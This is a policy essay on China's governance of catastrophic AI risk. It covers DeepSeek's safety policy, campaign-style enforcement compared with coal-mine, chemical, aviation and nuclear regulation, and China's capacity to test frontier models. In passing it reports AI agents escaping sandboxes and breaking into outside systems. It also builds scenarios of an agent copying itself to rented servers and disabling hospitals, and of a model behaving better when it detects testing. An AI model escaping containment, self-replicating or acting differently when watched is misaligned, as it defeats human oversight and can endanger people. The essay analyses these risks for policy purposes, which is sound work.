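DeepSeek's drafters probably consulted foreign frameworks, whether or not a Chinese official had encouraged them to write a policy. Three of the policy's four risks (cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control) are not among the 31 that companies must test for when they file. But the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses the same term as the policy, "systemic risk", and singles out almost the same four.

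DeepSeek had made a similar promise in December 2024, when it and 16 other Chinese companies signed a set of AI Safety Commitments, according to a Carnegie Endowment commentary published the next month. The commitments included having testers look for severe threats, and they resembled those that leading AI companies had made at a summit in Seoul.

DeepSeek then published little about such tests. In September 2025 DigiTimes, citing the *South China Morning Post* and its unnamed sources, reported that the company had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. Three months later Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the documentation for DeepSeek's V3.2 model. It said that skipping them would have been extremely irresponsible, but acknowledged that the company might have run tests and kept the results private.

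Other Chinese developers have a similar record. Actualno cites an October 2026 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for only 3.6% (about 31) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. Many of the others were presumably small or specialised, so the share for the most capable models may be higher.

Experts told DigiTimes that companies kept quiet about AI risks because the authorities were watchful and bad news could damage market confidence. If they were right, DeepSeek's decision to publish a policy that names loss of control suggests it no longer expected trouble for raising the subject. Easing that worry is a weaker form of state influence than an order, but it may have been enough to get DeepSeek to publish.

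DeepSeek also had its own reasons. It remains committed to open weights, and officials have less reason to restrict all open releases if a company shows it can hold back a dangerous model. DeepSeek was also following its American competitors. Liu Xiaojie mentions that OpenAI had paused training of internal models to meet its safety standards and that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January.

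The most likely explanation is therefore that DeepSeek chose the policy itself, partly in anticipation of what the government might soon require. The next few months should provide better evidence. If Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.AI publish policies with the same tiers and similar wording, a regulator probably asked for them. If their policies differ widely or never appear, it becomes more likely that DeepSeek acted on its own.

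### How observers read Beijing's intentions

Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment see Chinese officials paying more attention to severe risks while remaining as concerned with content as before. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as largely seeing AI as a powerful technology that people can govern. The two readings are compatible, because an official who thinks AI is governable may still want rules against losing control of it. But such an official will probably see less need to slow its development.

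A more sceptical reading is that Beijing regards much of the talk about catastrophe as an American tactic. *Craintes sur l'IA*, from the French technology site Clubic, reports that China had largely dismissed American warnings about loss of control, and that as late as early autumn 2026 Beijing accused Anthropic of raising the alarm to push Chinese companies out of the AI race. Clubic doesn't say who made the accusation, and its report that China dismissed the warnings fits poorly with two versions of an official framework that warn of the same danger. But a government can believe in a risk and still distrust a foreign competitor that proposes slowing everyone down in response.

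Webster concludes that officials did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, since the government could have stopped Chinese companies from publishing their weights. This is reasonable if officials weighed the risks of each model. But nobody in government may have tested these models for dangerous abilities, since the filing rules didn't require such a test before the weights were published. In that case, the releases are weaker evidence of how much risk officials would knowingly accept.

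He doubts that fear of dissidents using open models would change officials' minds, because the authorities already watch the platforms dissidents would need to reach people. He considers a cyberattack on Chinese systems a more likely trigger, though an attacker would need skill and computing power as well as a good model. Another is a demonstration that AI can help someone create a dangerous pathogen. Even then, he thinks officials might settle for milder measures, such as removing key information from training data.

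Officials may also think they can wait. Several Chinese experts told Webster that if AI produces extraordinary dangers, the Americans will probably encounter them first, which would give Beijing time to block a release. The Americans did encounter one first in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. But Kimi K3 got past the British sandbox only a month later. Although it did far less damage, officials counting on a six-month lead may have much less time than they think.

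## Would campaigns work against catastrophic AI risk?

A campaign could do a lot of good after an AI disaster in China, but it would be a weak way to prevent one. The authorities can take an AI service offline across the country within days. To prevent a catastrophe, they would have to spot a dangerous model before it did harm, perhaps while only its developer had access to it. They would also have to keep looking between campaigns.

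The table lists five things that controlling such a risk requires, and how well a campaign provides them.

| Requirement | How well a campaign meets it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Action before harm | Usually poorly | Most drives respond to a problem that people can already see |
| Continuous coverage | Poorly | Effort moves to another target when the drive ends |
| Sight of internal development | Poorly | Officials rely on complaints, patrols and companies' own checks |
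| Technical evaluators | Only if they already exist | A drive can borrow experts but can't train them in two months |
| Willingness to stop a leading firm | Well, if the leadership wants it | Orders from the top override local and ministerial protection |

### What a campaign does well

The response to a coal mine disaster in 2026 shows how fast the Chinese state can move. On the evening of Friday 22 May, a gas explosion at the Liushenyu mine in Shanxi province killed at least 82 people. By the next evening, the State Council had sent a team to investigate the company, the local authorities and the industry's regulators, according to Xinhua's *State Council vows to thoroughly, uncompromisingly probe coal mine explosion* (2026). The German broadcaster DW reported that Beijing also ordered a nationwide clampdown on falsified safety data and other offences in mines. Di's *Safety inspections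 sweep China's mines after deadly Shanxi accident* (2026) describes local leaders in four provinces inspecting mines that same weekend, one of them late at night. Some of this was probably for show, since a county Party secretary can't judge a gas drainage system on a brief visit. But every mine owner in those counties learned that safety was now a personal concern of the local leader.

The same speed would help against a dangerous AI service. The CAC could have a chatbot removed from app stores within days, as it did with DiDi's app in 2021, and order cloud companies to stop hosting it.

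A campaign also gets agencies to work together. If criminals used a model to attack hospital networks, the CAC, the police, the state security ministry and the health authorities would each hold part of the evidence, but these agencies normally compete for influence. A campaign can overcome local protection too. A city gains tax revenue and prestige from a leading AI developer based there, much as Chinese cities have gained from their big polluters. Central inspection teams did make those polluters cut back for a while.

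Many governments would struggle to do any of this so quickly. But these strengths mostly help officials act on a danger they already know about.

### Four safe months in twelve

An invented example shows how much protection a temporary drive gives. Take a firm that complies with safety rules only during a four-month campaign, like the one in the earlier example about fines. Suppose the chance of a severe accident is 1% in a month when it doesn't comply and 0.1% in a month when it does. The chance of at least one accident in a year is

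1 − (chance of getting through all twelve months safely).

| Enforcement | Calculation | Chance in one year | Chance in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − 0.99¹² | 11.4% | 45% |
| Four-month campaign every year | 1 − 0.99⁸ × 0.999⁴ | 8.1% | 34% |
| Steady, all year | 1 − 0.999¹² | 1.2% | 6% |

The campaign achieves about a third of what steady enforcement does, because it covers four months of the year. For air pollution, that may be well worth having, since people breathe cleaner air during those months and the authorities can send the inspectors back if the air gets bad again.

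Enforcing the rules after an accident helps much less when the harm can't be undone. Suppose that nobody enforces them until the first accident, and that the shock then makes the firm comply for good. Over ten years, this reaction lowers the expected number of accidents from 1.2 to about 0.75, but the chance of at least one stays at 70%. The reaction is valuable if each accident is a warehouse fire, but most of the benefit comes too late if the first one is an engineered epidemic.

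The example also assumes that every month is equally risky, which is unlikely for AI. The risk of losing control of a system may be highest in the weeks when a developer first runs a much more capable model. Suppose that, without compliance, the monthly chance is 2.5% in four such months and 0.25% in the other eight. The yearly chance with no enforcement is still 11.4%. A campaign that covers the four risky months lowers it to 3.0%, and one that misses all four only lowers it to 10.6%. So a well-timed campaign could work quite well, but to time it the CAC would have to know when developers were about to run a much more capable model.

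### What coal mines show

China has run safety drives in its coal mines for decades, and deaths have fallen sharply over that time. Official figures put coal mine deaths at nearly 7,000 in 2002. *Deaths from coal mine accidents in China fall to new low* (2019), by the Hong Kong labour rights group China Labour Bulletin, reports 333 deaths in 2018, the first year with fewer than 0.1 per million tons of coal. By 2020 the number was 225. The official 2020 figures roughly matched the group's own records, according to its article *China trumpets new coal mine safety achievements in 2020*. Drives that closed small, dangerous mines probably contributed, since a closed mine can't easily reopen. But mines also bought better machinery and the state built up a permanent inspectorate, so the campaigns don't explain the whole decline.

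The worst accidents have not disappeared, however. An open-pit mine collapse in Inner Mongolia killed 53 people in 2023, and the Liushenyu accident came after it. A country can lower its average number of deaths while rare, very large accidents continue, and those are the accidents that matter for catastrophic AI risk.

The authorities already knew a good deal about Liushenyu. The national mine safety regulator put it on a list of disaster-prone mines in 2024 because of its high gas content, according to Associated Press' *82 dead in China’s worst coal mine disaster in years* (2026). Global Times' *State Council investigation team opens public reporting channels* (2026) says the company had received at least five penalties in five years. One was a fine in 2025, after regulators discovered hidden workfaces, which are coal-cutting areas that a company keeps off its plans. A nationwide crackdown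 had by then shut 510 hidden workfaces, according to Caixin's *Deadly Mine Blast Exposes Hidden Operations in China’s Coal Sector* (2026), but the company paid its fine and kept mining illegally.

The Straits Times' *Hidden tunnels, fake doors* explains how the mine fooled inspectors. The mine kept two sets of plans and two surveillance systems, one of each for official visits. Workers made false doors from wire mesh and plastic sacks sprayed with mortar to look like the tunnel's rock wall. When inspectors were coming, someone outside warned the workers, who shut the doors and smeared them with coal ash. On the night of the explosion, the official log showed 124 people underground, but there were 247.

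Inspectors elsewhere also found problems without preventing deaths. The Songzao mine in Chongqing failed an inspection in June 2020, but only one of its sites reportedly closed. A fire there killed 16 miners that September, two weeks after the mine hosted a conference on preventing gas build-up, according to China Labour Bulletin's *Government inspections fail to protect China’s coal miners* (2020). Another of the group's articles, *Coal mines hastily restart production to manage energy crisis*, reports that the city of Guiyang had four people to do spot checks, and that mines typically paid a fine and carried on.

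Local officials can also lower the number of accidents for a few weeks without making anything safer. *The impact of political cycle* (Nie, Jiang and Wang, 2013) used monthly figures on coal mine accidents for each province from 2000 to 2010. Accidents and deaths fell significantly during the annual meetings of provincial legislatures, when officials badly want calm. The mines seem to have dug less coal during the meetings without improving their safety measures. The fall was larger where the media were more active and where the vice governor in charge of safety might stay on for another term. An AI campaign could have a similar result if developers postponed their launches until it ended and then released the same models.

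AI developers would be easier to inspect than coal mines in some ways and harder in others. China has thousands of coal mines but perhaps ten companies that train models near the frontier, so inspectors could visit all of them regularly. Large training runs also need thousands of chips, which are harder to hide than a tunnel. But a finished model is a set of files, and a developer could show inspectors a weaker version more easily than a miner can build a false door. Inspectors can measure the danger in a mine directly with a gas meter, but no instrument measures a model's ability to help design a virus, so even an inspector who found the right files would still have to test them.

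### When officials manage the count

The central government could respond to such failures by making officials' careers depend on safety. It tried this in 2004, when it gave each province yearly limits on several kinds of accidental death. Exceeding a limit hurt officials' chances of promotion.

Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, examined the death counts that provinces reported near these "death ceilings". Nobody can control accidents precisely, so if the ceiling is 50 and officials count honestly, about as many provinces should report 51 or 52 deaths as report 49 or 50. Instead, for every category of accident, the number of provinces dropped sharply just above the ceiling, which suggests that officials had manipulated the figures to stay under it.

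The ceilings may still have saved lives. Reported accidental deaths fell more in provinces that also gave city officials incentives for safety, though some of the extra fall could come from more officials having a reason to hide deaths. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Fisman said that anyone designing such incentives has to expect both real safety improvements and manipulated figures.

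An AI campaign would probably face the same problem if the leadership judged provinces by their number of serious AI incidents. A province could keep the number low by describing an escape from a test environment as a software fault. An AI incident would also be easier to hide than the death of a miner, whose family and workmates know he is gone. If an agent got onto another company's server and did no damage, the only evidence may be a log that the developer controls. Researchers also could not detect the manipulation in the same way, because they would need many provinces reporting incident counts near the limit, and serious AI incidents should be rare.

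### Tianjin and the drive that followed

On 12 August 2015, a fire at a hazardous chemicals warehouse in the port of Tianjin set off explosions that killed 173 people, many of them firefighters. The company that ran the warehouse had handled dangerous goods without a licence for a time and stored them much closer to homes than the rules allowed. Within days, the central government ordered nationwide checks of sites handling hazardous chemicals and explosives. Courts later sentenced 49 officials and company staff.

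Nineteen days after Tianjin, while that drive was under way, an explosion at a chemical plant in Dongying, Shandong province, killed 13 people. In March 2019 an explosion killed 78 at a plant in Xiangshui, Jiangsu province, where national inspectors had listed 13 safety problems the year before. A deadly accident and a national drive weren't enough to make these plants safe. The drive may still have prevented other accidents in China's huge chemical industry, so two explosions don't prove that it failed.

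Chemical inspectors had an easier job than AI inspectors would have. They could weigh the ammonium nitrate in a warehouse, compare it with a legal limit and measure the distance to the nearest flats. They also knew the chemicals would still be there the next day, whereas a company can copy a model to another country in hours.

### Aviation and nuclear power

China regulates some dangerous industries, such as aviation, through routine enforcement rather than relying on campaigns. The Civil Aviation Administration of China has to approve an aircraft design, an airline and a pilot before any of them can carry passengers, and it inspects them all year. Chinese airlines had no fatal airliner crashes between August 2010 and March 2022, when a China Eastern jet crashed with 132 people on board. The regulator then ordered a two-week safety check of the whole industry, but this campaign added to existing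 routine enforcement, and the inspectors who carried it out knew the airlines well.

The aviation regulator has also acted early. In March 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, the second to crash within five months. The regulator grounded the model the next day, before any other major regulator did, and Chinese airlines had to park 96 aircraft. No Chinese MAX had crashed, and nobody had yet proved what was wrong with the plane.

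Another permanent body, the National Nuclear Safety Administration, regulates nuclear power. It issues separate licences for a plant's site, construction and operation, and stations inspectors at the plants. After the Fukushima disaster in Japan in March 2011, the State Council ordered checks of all Chinese nuclear plants and stopped approving new ones until October 2012. So China held back large state-owned firms, in an industry it considered strategic, for 19 months because of a disaster in another country. However, it let existing reactors keep running, and people around the world had watched the Fukushima buildings explode on television.

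A standing AI regulator would make more mistakes than aviation and nuclear regulators do. Aviation regulators learned what to test from decades of crashes, and they share detailed international standards. A reactor takes years to build, stays in one place and runs on fuel that inspectors can count. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, release new models every few months, and nobody knows which tests would reliably predict a catastrophe. A standing regulator could still learn from its mistakes, because the same people would test the next model.

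### Who in China can test a frontier model?

China has people who know how to run such tests. Researchers at the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tested eight Chinese models and five American ones in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The tests covered hacking, manipulation, deception, self-replication and AI systems that change their own behaviour as they build up memories and tools. The models quickly solved simple and moderately hard hacking exercises but failed those that needed long planning. Newer models are much more capable, so the methods now matter more than these scores.

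The laboratory chose from models that developers had released by the end of January 2026, so it could not study those still used only in-house. Fangcun AI's tests of DeepSeek had the same limit because they came after the release.

In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety research group, also published a framework for what should happen when a model does badly. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. A model near a yellow line gets more safeguards and oversight, and crossing a red line can halt its development or release. A regulator could adopt these thresholds, but for now they are voluntary for companies.

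Several government-linked bodies test models too. One of them, a research institute called the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), examined 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu in 2025 and rated two as high risk. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of CAICT's concerns was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT invited companies to register for a new round of tests in June and July 2026, with certificates afterwards. A company that expected a bad result could presumably choose not to register.

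In May 2026 the national computer emergency team announced its own initiative to test AI cybersecurity, with guidance from the CAC and other agencies (Digital Policy Alert, *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative*, 2026). In July a research centre under the industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists the benchmark's six subjects as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five groups, the same numbers as in the CAC's filing test, so it probably uses much the same list. If so, it will include little on weapons or loss of control. That would fit the wider pattern that CAICT itself described, according to a summary in the newsletter AI Safety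 in China, in which foreign tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and Chinese tests emphasise compliance with domestic laws and values.

China lacks an organisation with both the skill to test a frontier model and the power to demand access to one. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutes, is its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. In mid-2025 the Carnegie Endowment found that it mainly represented China abroad and did not seem set up to test models independently. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* called it more a platform for engagement than a system of supervision. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written after a US executive order of June 2026, counts at least eight Chinese ministries and agencies with a stake in the matter, but no evaluator with clear authority. It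 says responsibility is also unclear in the United States, where the new evaluation process is voluntary.

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* is more optimistic. It argues that Chinese regulators have the authority and capacity to enforce rules like the European ones on catastrophic risk, because they already make companies follow far more burdensome rules on content. This is a good argument about authority, at least for services the public can use, but a less convincing one about capacity. A local office that can check a list of 10,000 forbidden words may have nobody who can tell whether a model's instructions for growing a bacterium would work. The CAC could hire or borrow such people, though, and China has enough of them for a small team.

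### After a domestic disaster

Suppose a leading Chinese developer is testing an AI agent that can find software flaws. The agent gets out of its test environment, copies itself to rented servers and disables the systems of several hospitals, and dozens of patients die. Zhang and colleagues count an event as a catastrophe if it causes at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage, so this would be a fairly small one.

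The hospitals and the local government would notice first, probably without knowing that an AI system was responsible. The police and the national computer emergency team would trace the attack. TC260 published a guide for such emergencies in September 2025. It lists ten categories of incident, four levels of severity, and steps for providers to take before, during and after an incident. The guide is voluntary, but it could at least help those involved agree on what to report and to whom.

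Once officials had identified the developer, the State Council would probably send a team, as it did to Liushenyu. The CAC could have the company's products removed nationwide and order every other developer to stop similar tests. A campaign would almost certainly begin within a week or two, with local offices competing to show results. Many would probably pull harmless chatbots, because those are easy to find and would count towards the total.

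The investigators could test the agent this time. The company could hardly refuse to hand over the model and its records, and specialists from the Shanghai laboratory and CAICT could run it in isolation. Finding out whether other developers' models could do the same would take longer, perhaps weeks. The investigators would rely heavily on the company's engineers, who would know best how the agent worked and where it might have copied itself, so detaining them on the first day could be a serious mistake. After the mine explosion, false maps and missing location data slowed the rescue while company officials were in custody.

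No campaign could guarantee that every copy was gone. Chinese cloud companies could search their own servers, but finding copies abroad would require help from foreign companies and governments. The campaign would be better at preventing a similar second disaster, if the first left the authorities time to act.

A campaign might also leave better rules behind. Two days after the Liushenyu explosion, the emergency ministry released revised criteria for major hazards in coal mines, which covered 17 categories and were to take effect on 1 July. Global Times reported that two of the provisions were closely related to the accident. Officials can't have written all of that in two days, so the text was presumably close to ready. An AI disaster could bring a draft standard into force just as quickly, but only if a draft with useful tests already existed. Enforcement would still have to continue after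 the campaign ended. Inspectors may need watching as well. ABC News' *China investigates mine-safety official for corruption after deadly gas explosion* (2026) reported that in July the authorities opened a corruption investigation into the top mine-safety official of a major coal region.

### Before any disaster

Now suppose nobody has been hurt. Employees at the same developer find in testing that an unreleased model can break out of its sandbox, and that it behaves better when it seems to detect that it is being tested. The company expects to release the model in six weeks and thinks it can fix the problem by then.

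The first difficulty is that the authorities may never hear of the result, because the filing rules don't cover internal use and the company could keep it to itself. Users can't report a model they have never seen, so any report would have to come from employees. After Liushenyu, one county in Shanxi offered up to 2 million yuan for information about a hidden workface, Caixin reports. The CAC could offer AI engineers a similar reward and protect those who came forward, which would be one of the cheapest ways to learn about internal models.

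If the CAC did hear of the danger, it would probably have to lead the response. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* names the CAC and its subordinate bodies as the best counterpart for talks on mandatory testing of frontier models. Some CAC officials already have this danger in mind. Wang Lihong, a senior official, said on 1 September that models bypassing sandboxes and attacking outside systems called for particular vigilance, according to The Standard. The CAC would need testers from the Shanghai laboratory or CAICT, who could examine the model only with the company's permission or an order from above. The state planning agency and the industry ministry, which want Chinese AI to succeed, would probably ask whether a delay was necessary.

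The test results might not settle the argument. Everyone can see that a mine was dangerous after it explodes, but the evidence before an AI disaster would be experiments in which the model misbehaved in some cases and not in others, and the company's own scientists could disagree in good faith about what they meant. Stopping the release would immediately cost the company money and give its competitors an advantage, and the officials who stopped it could never prove that they had prevented a disaster.

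Politics would make the decision harder. In September 2026, the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development. CNA reported that a *China Daily* editorial described the call as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and that the *Global Times* said the real aim was to hold back Chinese AI. An official who proposed pausing a Chinese model might therefore seem to be helping the Americans. He could point out that China paused nuclear approvals after Fukushima and grounded the 737 MAX without first having an accident of its own. But both decisions followed real accidents abroad, and the 737 MAX is an American plane. The leadership might therefore act more readily after an AI disaster abroad than after a worrying test result at home.

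A campaign before any disaster would still be useful if it focused on tasks that companies need to do only once. In two months, the CAC could make every frontier developer register its largest models, including internal ones, and hand over its existing safety results. It could also require each developer to publish a frontier safety policy like DeepSeek's. Zhang and colleagues recommend that China make such policies mandatory, along with tests for catastrophic risks. They compare these requirements to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, whereas much emergency planning is more like a fire escape.

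Testing has to continue as new models appear, but it may not need a large bureaucracy. If ten companies each finish four major models a year, a permanent team would have 40 to test, fewer than one a week. Each test could take several specialists weeks, so the team might need a hundred people or more. That is a small number for a state that deletes millions of posts in a single campaign. Campaigns make sense for policing a billion internet users because inspectors are scarce, but that is a much weaker reason to use them on ten companies.
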